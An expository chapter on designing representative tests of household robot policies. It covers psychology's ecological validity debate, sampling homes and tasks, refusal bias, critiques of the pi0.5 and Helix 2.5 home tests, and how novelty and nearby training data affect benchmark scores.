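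Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in 1983. He wrote that their purpose is often to test what a theory predicts inside the laboratory, not to predict what happens outside it, as critics assume. An artificial experiment can also show that something is possible, even if it rarely happens. Mook's best-known example is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which preferred a warm cylinder of terry cloth to a wire "mother" with a rubber nipple. Wild monkeys never face that choice, but Harlow was testing the theory that infants love their mothers because mothers relieve hunger, and the monkeys' preference counted against it.

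Mook's defence applies well to some robot tests. Jiang and colleagues built a small model that could not read instructions, and its high LIBERO score showed that doing well on the benchmark doesn't require language. That result holds even though nobody would use such a model in a kitchen. The defence does not cover a team that reports a success rate for homes, because that team is estimating how often something happens.

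Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, attacked the movement that had followed Neisser. They distinguished whether a method is lifelike from whether its conclusions hold elsewhere, two questions that the movement's supporters tended to treat as one. Both qualities are desirable, but when researchers had to choose, Banaji and Crowder preferred an artificial method with general conclusions to a lifelike method without them.

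One study that Banaji and Crowder criticized was based on a 47-day bicycle tour of Scandinavia. A psychologist kept count of small events, such as how many postcards his wife sent, and tested her memory of them about three months later. She did better than people who had not been on the trip and could only guess. Banaji and Crowder asked what anyone had learned from this that a simple laboratory experiment would not have shown with better controls.

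Their example of the opposite case is an experiment in which people memorized made-up names on a screen. Participants remembered the names best when the gaps between repetitions grew steadily longer. The set-up was artificial, but anyone who has to learn a list can use the result.

Their most useful argument for test designers is that real situations differ so much that a result from one need not hold in the next. Although a friend's kitchen is real, a robot's success there is evidence about one kitchen, just as its success in the laboratory is.

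This argument doesn't undermine Brunswik's proposal, because he meant to handle variety by sampling many situations. Banaji and Crowder's preference for the laboratory also depends on their goal of finding general principles of memory. They compared psychology with chemistry, where a reaction in a test tube follows the same laws as one in a cake. Nobody has found similar laws for predicting a robot's success rate in one kitchen from its rate in another.

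Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. *Memory metaphors and the real-life/laboratory controversy* (1996) points out that laboratory researchers mostly counted how many items a person recalled, while everyday-memory researchers asked how accurately the person's account matched what had happened. A witness who recalls four details correctly and one who recalls the same four but invents six more score equally on the first measure but not the second. The two groups could therefore reach different conclusions about a person's memory even if they tested it in the same setting.

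### The vagueness of "real-world"

In another 2020 paper, *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues object to how researchers call for studies that are more "real-world" or "ecologically valid". These researchers seldom define either term, so one can praise an experiment that another dismisses without either having to give a reason.

Psychologists argued about whether tests reflect real life before they had terms for the problem. At the end of the nineteenth century, Edward Thorndike put hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch, and timed their escapes. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything specific that was wrong with them.

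Holleman and colleagues think the usual substitutes, "natural" and "complex", are no better. For example, vision scientists often use a blurred striped patch as a stimulus and consider it simple because a short formula describes it. But a person who has to look at hundreds of these patches may find a photograph of zebras far easier to make sense of.

Holleman and colleagues propose that researchers name the specific situation they are studying. They discuss a study where pairs of people baked a cake together and seldom looked at each other. The researchers compared this result with other "real-world" studies and concluded that they could not say how much people look at a partner in any given real-world interaction. Holleman and colleagues reply that real-world interaction is not a single kind of thing. They would rather have separate findings about attention while baking a cake, sharing a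 meal or sitting in a waiting room, and then see what these have in common.

Schmuckler agrees that researchers often treat "ecological validity" as a formality to satisfy or use it to attack others' work. He is less troubled that the meaning has drifted from Brunswik's, because ideas change as people work with them. Engineers have the same problem with the term. Pinson, Janowski and Gross, in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, found 118 engineering papers that used it in the title or abstract. Of these, 44 never used it in the body, and another 37 used it there without defining it. Pinson and colleagues would replace it with "mundane realism" for how closely a test resembles everyday conditions, and "external validity" for whether its results hold in another setting.

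Robot researchers use "real-world" at least as loosely, applying it to any test with a physical robot, whether at a laboratory bench or in a stranger's living room.

### Resemblance and prediction

Neuropsychologists distinguish a test's realism from its validity because they test people with brain injuries partly to find out whether a patient can live alone, cook or handle money. A test has verisimilitude if its tasks resemble those of daily life, such as planning a shopping trip. It has veridicality if its scores predict how well the patient copes at home. Designers can make the tasks realistic, but to find out whether the scores predict how patients cope, they have to compare them with records of daily life.

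Holleman and colleagues describe both kinds of effort. Some clinicians, worried that the standard tests were too abstract, wrote new ones based on everyday activities or built virtual shops and kitchens. Others compared test scores with observations of patients and with patients' own reports. Researchers have not always kept to this distinction. Pinson and colleagues cite a review of 514 neuropsychology articles, which found that researchers defined and used "ecological validity" inconsistently.

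Brunswik describes a depth perception test that military doctors gave recruits during the Second World War. Recruits had to line up two or three rods at the same distance, using an apparatus that removed nearly every depth cue except the slight difference between the two eyes' views. According to Brunswik, people generally agreed afterwards that the scores showed no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing an aircraft, although he gives no figure. He thought this was predictable, because pilots use almost none of the remaining cues when landing.

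Brunswik nevertheless wrote that statistical evidence of prediction must take precedence over a test's similarity to the task, and that this evidence may favour a test that looks unrelated. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), a defence of laboratory research on aggression, likewise argues that a realistic setting is not enough to establish whether a result carries over to other situations, which requires evidence.

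### Testing symptom checkers on patients' own words

Kopka and colleagues applied representative design to symptom checkers, apps that advise people whether to go to an emergency room, see a doctor or stay at home. Researchers had usually tested these apps on 45 short case descriptions that clinicians wrote from textbooks and similar sources. A typical description includes the word "dyspnea" and the results of a physical examination, but someone at home with a cough doesn't write like that and has no examination results.

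The researchers first defined the situation they cared about, in which a person without medical training has new symptoms and is deciding whether to seek care. They then collected all 8,794 posts from two weeks on an online forum where people ask doctors medical questions. After removing duplicates and very long posts, they drew from the rest at random and rejected posts that didn't fit the situation, such as those from people who had already seen a doctor. They also set quotas so the mix of complaints matched what users typically enter into such an app. They read 526 posts to get 45. They corrected little in these beyond typing errors and units, and had two physicians decide the right advice for each.

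| | Clinicians' cases | Patients' posts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 symptom checkers, correct advice | 48.9% | 67.8% |
| 5 language models, correct advice | 57.8% | 67.6% |
| Laypeople, correct advice | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Laypeople, emergencies recognized | 67.5% | 78.6% |
| Laypeople, self-care cases recognized | 46.7% | 34.6% |

The apps did much better on the patients' posts, and their ranking changed. The app that came first on the clinicians' cases tied for seventh on the posts, and one that had come eighth tied for first. Anyone who chose an app based on the older test might therefore have chosen badly. Laypeople's average barely moved because they recognized more of the emergencies but fewer of the cases that needed no doctor.

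The study can't show what caused the differences. The posts differed from the older cases in wording, in the mix of illnesses and in how clear-cut the right answer was, and Kopka and colleagues say any of these could be responsible. The scoring may also have helped the apps, because two students entered each post and the researchers counted an app as correct if either student got the right advice from it.

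The researchers also did not follow any patients to see how well the apps served them. The posts resemble the intended use more closely than the clinicians' cases do, but the study did not measure which set better predicts an app's performance with its users. Kopka and colleagues cite earlier work from other fields in which representative cases better predicted real-world performance. They advise researchers to draw new cases for each use rather than adopt the 45 posts as a standard set, partly because language models may have trained on any set that is already public.

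### What follows for the kitchen test

None of these psychologists wrote about testing robots, so applying their conclusions to the counter-clearing robot is an inference. It seems a fairly safe one, because the argument about sampling doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine takes the test.

The team should begin by replacing "real-world kitchens" with a description that lets an outsider decide whether a given kitchen counts. One such description might be "kitchens in occupied homes in one city, on weekday evenings after a meal, with whatever the residents have left on the counter." A success rate from that test would not apply to restaurant kitchens, or to the same homes on the morning after a party.

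The description covers situations as well as buildings, so the team has to sample both. Even a perfect sample of homes would not be enough if the operators tidied each counter and laid out the same six mugs, because the clutter would not be representative. The main test should also preserve natural combinations of conditions. If small kitchens tend to have crowded counters and poor light, the team should leave them that way, and vary light and clutter separately in its own kitchen when it wants to know why the robot fails.

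The team also has to check whether its test predicts how well the robot works in everyday use. After the trials, it could leave the robot in a few more homes for two weeks and record how often it clears the counter when residents ask. If the robot succeeded in 60% of the trials but on only 40% of residents' requests, the trials may have made the task easier than it is in everyday use. Perhaps the operators always parked the robot in a good starting position, or the residents kept out of its way because they knew it was a test. With only a few homes, the gap could also be partly chance. Scores from the mock kitchen or a simulator need the same comparison before anyone uses them in place of visits to homes.

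## Choosing the environments to test in

After the counter-clearing team has described the kitchens its claim will cover, it needs 30 homes to test in. If it picks the homes that are easiest to get access to, its success rate may hold only for homes of that kind. Survey researchers have the same problem when they sample people, and their procedure needs few changes to work for buildings.

### From a claim to a list of homes

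The team first writes its claim in one sentence, with a blank for the result: "On a weekday evening, in a home in this city that the robot has never entered, it clears the kitchen counter without human help in __% of attempts." A team that waits until it has seen the homes will be tempted to word the claim to suit them.

The sentence implies a target population of places and another of tasks. The team needs to define both in enough detail to settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether a shared kitchen in a student residence counts, or whether clearing the counter includes wiping it.

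Next, the team lists the homes it could reach, which survey researchers call a sampling frame. A city's address register makes a good frame because it covers nearly every home. People who sign up for a company's news about robots probably differ from their neighbours in income, age and type of home, so the company's mailing list makes a poor frame.

Even a good sampling frame contains homes that the robot can't enter, such as those with steps at the front door if the robot moves on wheels. The team can keep these homes in and count each one as a failure, or leave them out and limit its claim to homes with step-free access instead of all homes in the city.

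### Strata and the random draw

A purely random draw of 30 homes can miss a whole type of home. If one home in ten is a newly built house, 4% of such draws will include no new houses (0.9³⁰), and another 14% will include only one. To prevent this, the team divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number of homes from each.

The team has to know which stratum a home belongs to before anyone visits it, and the strata should differ in ways that affect the robot's performance. *π0.5* lists unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that are physically hard to open among the persistent difficulties in some of its environments. No register records drawer handles, but many record a building's age and type, which are probably related to the kitchen's size and fittings. Splitting homes into two groups by age and two by type gives four strata. Adding several more splits would leave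 most strata with one home or none.

Within each stratum, the team numbers the addresses, has a computer put them in random order, and keeps the order and the random seed so that an outsider can repeat the draw. Staff then work down the list. If a household refuses, they go to the next address in the same stratum rather than to a neighbour who shows interest in the robot.

Driving a robot all over a city is expensive, so the team may prefer to draw a few neighbourhoods first and then several homes in each. Every home still has a chance of being selected, but homes on the same street often have similar kitchens, so the team learns less about the city from 30 homes on five streets than from 30 scattered across it.

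### Refusals and exclusions

A random draw determines whom the team asks, but the residents decide whether to let it in. When the homes that the team misses differ from those it tests, the error in the success rate is

share of homes missed × (success rate in tested homes − success rate in missed homes).

Suppose the team has to approach 120 households to get 30 that agree. The robot succeeds in 60% of trials in those 30 homes but would have succeeded in only 40% of trials in the other 90, perhaps because people with crowded kitchens were more likely to refuse. The true success rate across all 120 homes is therefore 45%, so the team's estimate is 15 percentage points too high. Testing 300 homes recruited in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 15 points too high.

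The team never learns the success rate in the homes it missed. If three-quarters of the homes are missing, the rate across all homes could be anywhere from 15%, if the robot always failed in the missing ones, to 90%, if it always succeeded. Either extreme is unlikely, and a little information narrows the range. Staff can ask everyone who refuses how many people live in the home and whether two people can pass each other in the kitchen. They can also compare households that agreed at once with those that agreed only after a second letter. If the robot does worse in the households that needed a second letter, it would probably do worse still in those that never agreed.

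How much refusals matter also depends on the claim. A company that plans to sell the robot may care mainly about people who would let one into their kitchen, and households that agree to a test resemble those customers more than the whole city does. The company should then limit its claim to such customers. A city council that wants to know whether the robot could help elderly residents at home can't discount refusals as easily.

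The team should also record exclusions made after the robot has arrived. Physical Intelligence removed trials of π0.5 that it had cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes, according to the paper *π0.5*. Removing a trial makes sense after a power cut, but if the operators cancel a trial because the robot got stuck in a narrow kitchen, removing it hides the kind of failure the test should find. Suppose eight trials average 80% progress and two more end because the robot got stuck. The score is 80% if the operators remove those two and 64% if they count them as zero. The team should write down in advance which causes justify removing a trial, and publish how many trials it removed for each.

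### Homes that are easy to get

Most robot tests use convenience samples, meaning homes the testers could easily get access to. Each way of getting access favours certain kinds of home.

Staff homes are the easiest to arrange. But employees are likely to live near the office and earn similar salaries, so their homes may be alike. They also know which tasks the robot does badly. An engineer who has seen it handle glass badly may unthinkingly put the wine glasses away before it arrives. Some staff homes may also have supplied training data, in which case they aren't unfamiliar environments.

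Rented homes avoid that last problem if the company has never used them before. But landlords have reason to keep furnished rentals bright and uncluttered, and these homes may lack everyday items such as post, medicines and homework. If the company chooses from listings with photographs, its staff may also pass over dark or cramped places, even without a rule against them.

People in every kind of home tidy up before visitors come. The team can reduce this problem by asking residents to leave the kitchen as it is and by agreeing on a range of evenings without saying which one it will choose.

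Convenience samples probably overestimate the robot's success rate more often than not, though a rented home with shiny black counters could be harder than the average kitchen. They are still useful for comparing two policies, because both policies face the same unusual homes, which distorts the comparison less than it distorts a success rate. But the size of the gap between the policies may differ in other homes.

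### Sampling tasks as well as places

Developers usually choose the test tasks themselves, and they know what their robot does well. The four tasks in the main tests of π0.5 all came from its training data. According to 华尔街见闻, Figure chose tidying, towel-folding and bed-making for its Helix 2.5 test because they require perception, walking, handling and two-handed coordination at the same time. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for testing a range of abilities, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of housework.

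BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household activities from Stanford, surveyed potential users instead. It collected about 2,000 activities, mostly from national surveys of how people spend their time and from the how-to site wikiHow, and had 1,461 people rate how much they would like a robot to do each one. Tedious cleaning jobs such as scrubbing a bathroom floor ranked near the top, and leisure activities near the bottom. The benchmark's 1,000 activities come mainly from the higher end of the ranking.

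For a test of household robots in general, a ranking like this can serve as the sampling frame for tasks, as an address register does for homes. The team would group the activities into strata such as cleaning, laundry and cooking, draw some at random from each, and record any it had to drop. If the team drops every job involving water because the robot isn't waterproof, it can no longer generalize its results to housework as a whole.

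The BEHAVIOR survey measured how much people want help with each task, not how often the task comes up. People may badly want a robot to clean the oven but need it only twice a year, while they clear the table every day. A success rate meant to predict a typical week should weight each task by how often residents would request it, using time-use surveys or residents' diaries. The BEHAVIOR ranking is more useful for deciding which abilities to develop.

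### Three homes for π0.5

Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 partly on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. The final test used three other homes, where the robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. *π0.5* reports consistent success on a variety of tasks in each home, but doesn't explain how the company chose the three homes.

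The company ran a more informative experiment in its mock kitchens and bedrooms, testing how performance depends on the number of locations in the training data. It trained versions of the model on mobile-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version was trained on the same number of distinct samples, so adding locations increased the variety of the data but not the amount. The average score on four chores generally rose with the number of locations. In a separate test, the robot had to pick out a named object. Its performance also improved with more locations, and it improved faster for familiar categories of object than for unfamiliar ones.

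A rising curve doesn't show how much further it could rise, so the company trained a comparison version whose data also included recordings from the test rooms. The version with 104 locations performed about as well without having seen those rooms. On the company's website, *π0.5* cites this as evidence that about 100 training environments, combined with the rest of the training data, can be enough for effective generalization.

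Comparing a robot with a version trained on the test rooms is a good way to measure how much unfamiliarity lowers a robot's score. If the robot scores 60% in new rooms and the version trained on those rooms scores 90%, unfamiliarity accounts for up to 30 points. If both score 60%, the robot has some other weakness, such as a poor grip, and training in more homes may not help much. Versions trained only on mobile-robot recordings, without the data from other robots and the web, did significantly worse, even when the recordings came from the test rooms.

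But this comparison was made only in rooms that the company had set up. Although the robot did about as well in the three real homes, it wasn't compared there with a version trained in those homes. If the mock rooms are more like a typical training home than many real homes are, unfamiliarity could reduce performance in those homes more than the experiment suggests.

The three-home test thus supports the claim that π0.5 can do these chores in some homes it has never seen. It doesn't establish an average success rate for homes, even in one city, or show that 100 training homes are enough for a robot that will work anywhere.

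### Thirty rented homes for Helix 2.5

Figure's chief executive announced the company's test on September 17, 2026, writing "We rented 30 homes in the Bay Area" (Adcock, 2026), and linked to a write-up called *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed account on a Korean developers' forum, gives the counts from the company's chart. The test compared two policies that had the same task training, but only one had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour.

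| Task | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Make a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last percentage as 9%, although the counts work out to 8.3%. The robot got no partial credit, so a trial that ended with 14 of 15 toys in the basket counted as a failure. So did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety.

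The homes were more varied than in most robot tests, since the robot had to use whatever sofas, beds and work surfaces it found there. Figure's staff made the mess, scattering toys they had brought over floors and furniture and rumpling towels and bedding they had also brought. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration video in which a person hands the robot the basket for the toys. A reporter for the Chinese technology site GeekPark watched the company's video and thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show homes, in 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That is one person's impression of selected footage. Figure posted about four hours of video, but the 87 successful towel trials alone would last at least seven hours if each took five minutes or more, as one demonstration did.

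The sample therefore represents, at best, furnished Bay Area rental homes with messes that Figure's staff made from objects they had brought. Even that depends on how Figure picked its 30 homes from those on offer, which it did not explain in its announcement. To support a claim about Bay Area homes in general, the test would also have to include owner-occupied homes and rooms that hold years of a family's belongings. A claim about American homes would also require tests in other regions, where houses and furniture may differ. The margin of error on the 56% accounts only for chance, not for how the homes were chosen.

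The evidence that Index helped is much stronger. Both policies faced the same kinds of homes, objects and starting conditions, so easy homes can't explain the difference between 35 and 237 successes. The benefit might be smaller or larger in more cluttered homes, but it is unlikely to disappear.

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with its previous model, Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where it would work. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and matched, across 30 unfamiliar homes, the success rate Helix 02 had reached at a single site. This resembles Physical Intelligence's comparison but is harder to interpret, because the two models worked in different places. If the single site was more difficult than the homes, equal success rates would be weak evidence of how much unfamiliarity affects performance.

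The overall 56% also depends on the mix of tasks, because each chore made up a third of the trials. A family with small children might ask the robot to tidy toys five times as often as to do either of the other chores. With those weights, the average would be 47%. The size of each task matters too. If the robot handled each towel independently and equally well, 62% for four towels would mean about 89% for one. 极客公园 notes that the result isn't comparable with the 99.1% that a rival, Sunday Robotics, reported for its ACT-2 model, because each of those trials involved one garment.

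极客公园 reports Figure's claim that the robot succeeded at least sometimes in all 30 homes. Success rates for each home would be more useful, because a 56% average could come from 30 similar homes or from a mix of easy and nearly impossible ones. The homes also can't all have had equal weight within each task, since 140 trials don't divide evenly among 30 homes.

Two of Figure's competitors drew harsher conclusions. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time, and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, took the failures as proof that Figure's method of imitating recorded behaviour doesn't generalize, because he defines generalization as working everywhere, every time. By that definition, a single failure is enough to show that a method doesn't generalize, so a sample of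 homes is hardly necessary. Zhao's criticism is more useful to a buyer, who would need the failure rate for homes like their own.

### A sample for the kitchen test

The counter-clearing team divides the city's address register by type of home and age of building. The shares in the table are invented, but the actual shares would come from a real register.

| Stratum | Share of the city's homes | Homes in proportion | Homes the team tests |
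|---|---|---|---|
| Flats built before 1980 | 30% | 9 | 8 |
| Flats built since 1980 | 20% | 6 | 6 |
| Houses built before 1980 | 40% | 12 | 10 |
| Houses built since 1980 | 10% | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 100% | 30 | 30 |

Three newer houses would be too few to learn much about that group, so the team tests six and takes the extra visits from the two largest strata. It then has to correct for this when it calculates the overall rate. Suppose the robot succeeds in 50% of trials in both kinds of older home, 60% in newer flats and 80% in newer houses, with the same number of trials in every home. The plain average over the 30 homes is 58%. Weighting each stratum by its share of the city gives

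0.30 × 50% + 0.20 × 60% + 0.40 × 50% + 0.10 × 80% = 55%.

The second figure is the one that belongs in the claim. The plain average gives the newer houses twice their proper weight.

The team also has to sample messes. With 13 trials per home, only the first can use the counter as the residents left it, because a successful trial clears the mess. The team can ask residents to photograph the counter after dinner every weekday for three weeks before the visit, so that it doesn't have to invent the other 12 arrangements. The operators then draw 12 of the 15 photographs at random and rebuild those scenes with the household's own dishes and food. Some residents will tidy up before taking the picture, so the team should compare the photographs with the counter it finds on arrival.

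Residents can supply the instructions too. They write beside each photograph what they would have asked the robot to do that evening, such as "clear everything except the fruit bowl". If many want only the dirty dishes moved, a test that always uses "clear the counter" covers only part of the task population, and the team has to add the other requests or narrow its claim.

Staff log each address they approach on its own line, with its stratum, the date and the outcome (tested, refused, no answer, outside the population or impossible for the robot to enter). They also record the reason for every trial they cancel. After the main trials, the team can record demonstrations in a few of the homes, retrain a copy of the policy on those demonstrations and test it in the same homes with new arrangements. A few fresh trials of the original policy on the same arrangements would let the team compare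 the two policies in real homes, a comparison that Physical Intelligence made only in mock rooms.

If 30 of 120 eligible households agreed, the team should also include those numbers in its claim: "In homes in this city whose residents agreed to a test (30 of the 120 we asked), the robot cleared the counter in 55% of attempts."

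## Deciding what must be new and ruling out rehearsal

The counter-clearing team now has a sample of 30 homes that its robot has never entered. A new home can still contain much that the policy was trained on, such as a best-selling mug that appears in hundreds of recordings. The team therefore has to specify which parts of each trial are new, and it needs evidence that nobody rehearsed them, on purpose or by accident.

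### Sorting changes by their effect

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues classify novelty using a scheme they call ★-Gen, or STAR-Gen. A change is visual if it alters the camera images at the start of a trial, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move the robot differently.

The scheme has three levels. A factor is one specific thing a tester can vary, such as lighting. An axis groups similar factors, so lighting, blur and contrast share an axis. The 22 kinds of change mentioned earlier are axes. A category contains all the axes with the same combination of labels. Three yes-or-no labels allow eight combinations, but one of these means no change, so there are seven categories.

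Making a mug heavier without altering its appearance is a purely behavioural change, which the policy can't detect from the first image. Raising the counter is both a visual and a behavioural change. Replacing a carrot with a courgette changes the image, the instruction and the grip. The seven categories cover every change for a policy that works from images and an instruction, but Gao, Belkhale and colleagues acknowledge that the axes within them are a matter of judgement.

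### "Put carrot on plate"

In their first case study, the researchers rebuilt a sink scene from BridgeData V2, a public collection of robot demonstrations. They tested three VLAs trained on it: OpenVLA, the smaller MiniVLA and a reimplementation of π0. Each model also trained on ten demonstrations of the carrot task in the rebuilt scene, so the scene was familiar and only the deliberate change was new. During testing, the researchers regularly compared live camera images with the recorded ones and corrected any drift.

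The table adds up the three models' results, with five trials per model for each change.

| Change to the base task | What it affects | Successes in 15 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12 |
| "Lift carrot and place on plate" | Instruction | 12 |
| "Put the orange object on the plate" | Instruction | 8 |
| "Put the object that is on the counter on the plate" | Instruction | 0 |
| Corn and a salt shaker added to the scene | Image | 10 |
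| Camera moved | Image | 1 |
| Sink table lower relative to the robot | Image and movement | 10 |
| Real baby carrot | Image and movement | 2 |
| "Put carrot in sink" | Instruction and movement | 13 |
| Ball instead of the carrot | All three | 4 |

Differences of two or three trials could easily be chance, but the drops to 0, 1 and 2 could not. The models handled a new verb but not a description of where the carrot was. A factor's difficulty also depends on the task. With the camera moved, π0 failed all five carrot trials but succeeded in all five trials of a similar task with a knife.

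Across the case study, the models struggled on most axes, including most of the semantic ones, even though all three were built on language models. Models that handled one visual change well tended to handle others well too, with an average correlation of 0.84. For semantic changes, the average correlation was −0.07. These figures come from a handful of models, but they suggest that testers short of time can skip some visual changes more safely than semantic ones.

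### One change at a time or a whole new kitchen

A new kitchen changes so much at once that a robot's failure there is hard to explain, so it helps to change one thing at a time. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier finding that new kitchen countertops hurt a robot's performance, though nobody could tell whether the counters' appearance or their height was to blame. *ManipArena* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this ambiguity by testing real robot arms in a booth with plain green walls and fixed lighting, where only the objects and their layout differ between trials. However, success in the booth is weak evidence that a robot will succeed in a kitchen.

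Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether the effects of single changes predict their combined effect. Xie and colleagues had a robot pick up named objects. It succeeded in 91.7% of trials in the original scene, 80.6% with new objects nearby, 52.8% with a new table surface and 50.0% with both changes. They concluded that most pairs of changes are no harder than the harder change alone. But if the two changes had reduced success independently, the expected rate would have been 46% (52.8% × 80.6% ÷ 91.7%), which a small test can't distinguish from 50%. Their simulations provide stronger evidence, with the success rate for 16 of 21 pairs falling within 6% of the rate for the harder change.

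The carrot and knife tasks were also barely harder with two changes than with one. The three models succeeded in 21 of 30 trials with extra objects in the scene, 21 of 30 with an orange plate, and 20 of 30 with both. The difference was only slightly larger in *EBench* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of 26 household, shop and factory tasks. Four policies succeeded in 21–41% of trials with new objects, and in 19–38% when the background and instruction wording were also new.

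Other studies found that combined changes did much more harm. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, 2024) reports that success in 20 simulated tasks fell by 30–50% under single kinds of change and by more than 75% under several at once. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLAs on selected combinations. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 to 2.9 as the number of kinds of change rose from one to three.

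Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. EBench's training data already varies backgrounds, objects and wording, and Xie and colleagues built their real-robot pairs from the factors that varied most in their data. A policy trained on varied data may succeed almost as often when two or three things change. But a new kitchen differs in many more ways. If ten differences each left 95% of successes intact, only about 60% would remain (0.95¹⁰).

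Some tests that appear to measure the combined effect of two changes can't. In one ManipArena task, a version of π0.5 averaged 10 out of 10 with black wired headphones but 0.5 with a white neckband pair. Other trials used different types of black headphones, all of which also appeared in the training data. But no trial used a black neckband pair or white headphones of a familiar type, so either the new shape or the new colour could have caused the whole drop on its own. The lower score also comes from only two trials.

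The counter-clearing team therefore needs both its 400 trials in homes, to estimate the success rate, and separate trials in its own test kitchen, to help explain the failures. If the robot does badly in a home with a dark, high counter, the engineers can darken the test counter first and then raise it. They could use two shortcuts from Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, who recoloured the sink in the camera images instead of painting it, and raised the robot instead of lowering the table.

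### Choosing among the combinations

If the team lists eight factors that vary between kitchens and picks three settings for each, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. At three minutes per trial, trying each combination once would take 328 hours of robot motion, and a single trial would provide little information about each combination.

The team can cover every pair of settings with far fewer arrangements. Four factors with three settings each have 81 combinations, but these nine arrangements include every pair of settings exactly once:

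| | 3 items | 8 items | 15 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Daylight** | Ceramic on a wooden counter | Glass on white | Plastic on black |
| **Ceiling lamp** | Glass on black | Plastic on wood | Ceramic on white |
| **Dim light** | Plastic on white | Ceramic on black | Glass on wood |

Running each arrangement ten times gives 90 trials, with each setting appearing in 30. The method can miss a problem that needs three particular settings at once. It can also make harmless settings look like problems. If the robot fails only with glass on black counters, its average drops equally for glass, black counters, ceiling lamps and three items. The team should rerun any suspicious arrangement, changing back one setting at a time.

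Before combining changes, the team should vary each one alone to find a strength that makes the task harder but not impossible, as Xiao and colleagues did. It can then add a few combinations that are common in real homes, such as dim light with a crowded counter.

### The meanings of "zero-shot"

Developers often use the term "zero-shot" to describe novelty, but they apply it to very different situations. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues use it for OpenVLA's attempts at the carrot task without demonstrations from their rebuilt scene. Few readers would guess from the term that this scene was a copy of one in the model's training data, which also contained the instruction "put carrot on plate", or that the researchers had adjusted the set-up until the model did reasonably well. They had good reason to adjust it, because they couldn't learn which changes make a task harder from a model that always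 fails.

In VLA-GAUGE, the "zero-shot score" covers both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task. The 12 models averaged 22.3% overall, with 32.9% on the familiar kinds and 7.2% on the unfamiliar ones.

General-purpose AI models complicate the term further. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control the benchmark's simulated robot without robot-specific training. It succeeded in 46.7% of trials, compared with 55.3% for the best policy trained on robot demonstrations. But before the test, another copy of GPT-6 Astra had studied one training demonstration of each task and written a detailed description, which the first copy used as a guide. The standard prompt also contained practical routines, such as lifting an object by one centimetre to check the grip. Yao and colleagues accurately call this single-shot learning, and keep "zero-shot"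 for an instruction that combined skills in a new way.

A tester who uses the term should therefore state which examples and adjustments the policy received and which parts of the test were new.

### How nearby training data can produce a high score

Jiang and colleagues showed how much a score can depend on where the training data comes from. The simulated benchmark SimplerEnv has four tasks for a small arm, each with 24 fixed starting arrangements. It doesn't restrict the training data, though developers usually use BridgeData V2, a set of recordings of a real robot. A high score suggests that a policy can carry its skills from reality into the simulator only if its training data came from real robots.

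The researchers wrote a script that performed the tasks in the simulator and used it to record 120 demonstrations per task, five around each official starting arrangement. They shifted the objects by only about 2.5 millimetres and turned them by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate policy for each task, with 22 million parameters and no earlier training on robot data.

The four small policies together succeeded in 91 of 96 trials. X-VLA, a 0.9-billion-parameter model trained broadly on real and simulated robots, had a reported success count of 92 out of 96. A version of the researchers' 90-million-parameter probe, trained on the usual BridgeData V2 recordings, failed every trial. That version differed from the small policies in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the nearby data mattered far more than model size.

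The small policies' score of 91 of 96 shows only that a policy can score this high without generalizing to conditions that differ from its training. It isn't a fair estimate of what such policies usually achieve, because Jiang and colleagues improved their demonstration script until the policies scored well. They also do not claim that the small policies are as capable as X-VLA. Jiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks either restrict the training data or require developers to report how similar it is to the test.

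Suppose two robots in the kitchen test each clear 60% of counters in the sampled homes. One trained in flats in the same city, many with the same fitted kitchens, and the other trained abroad. Both results are valid estimates for that city because the team drew the homes at random. But only the second robot's result shows that its skill carries over to kitchens far from those it trained in, which matters to anyone who wants to use either robot in another city.

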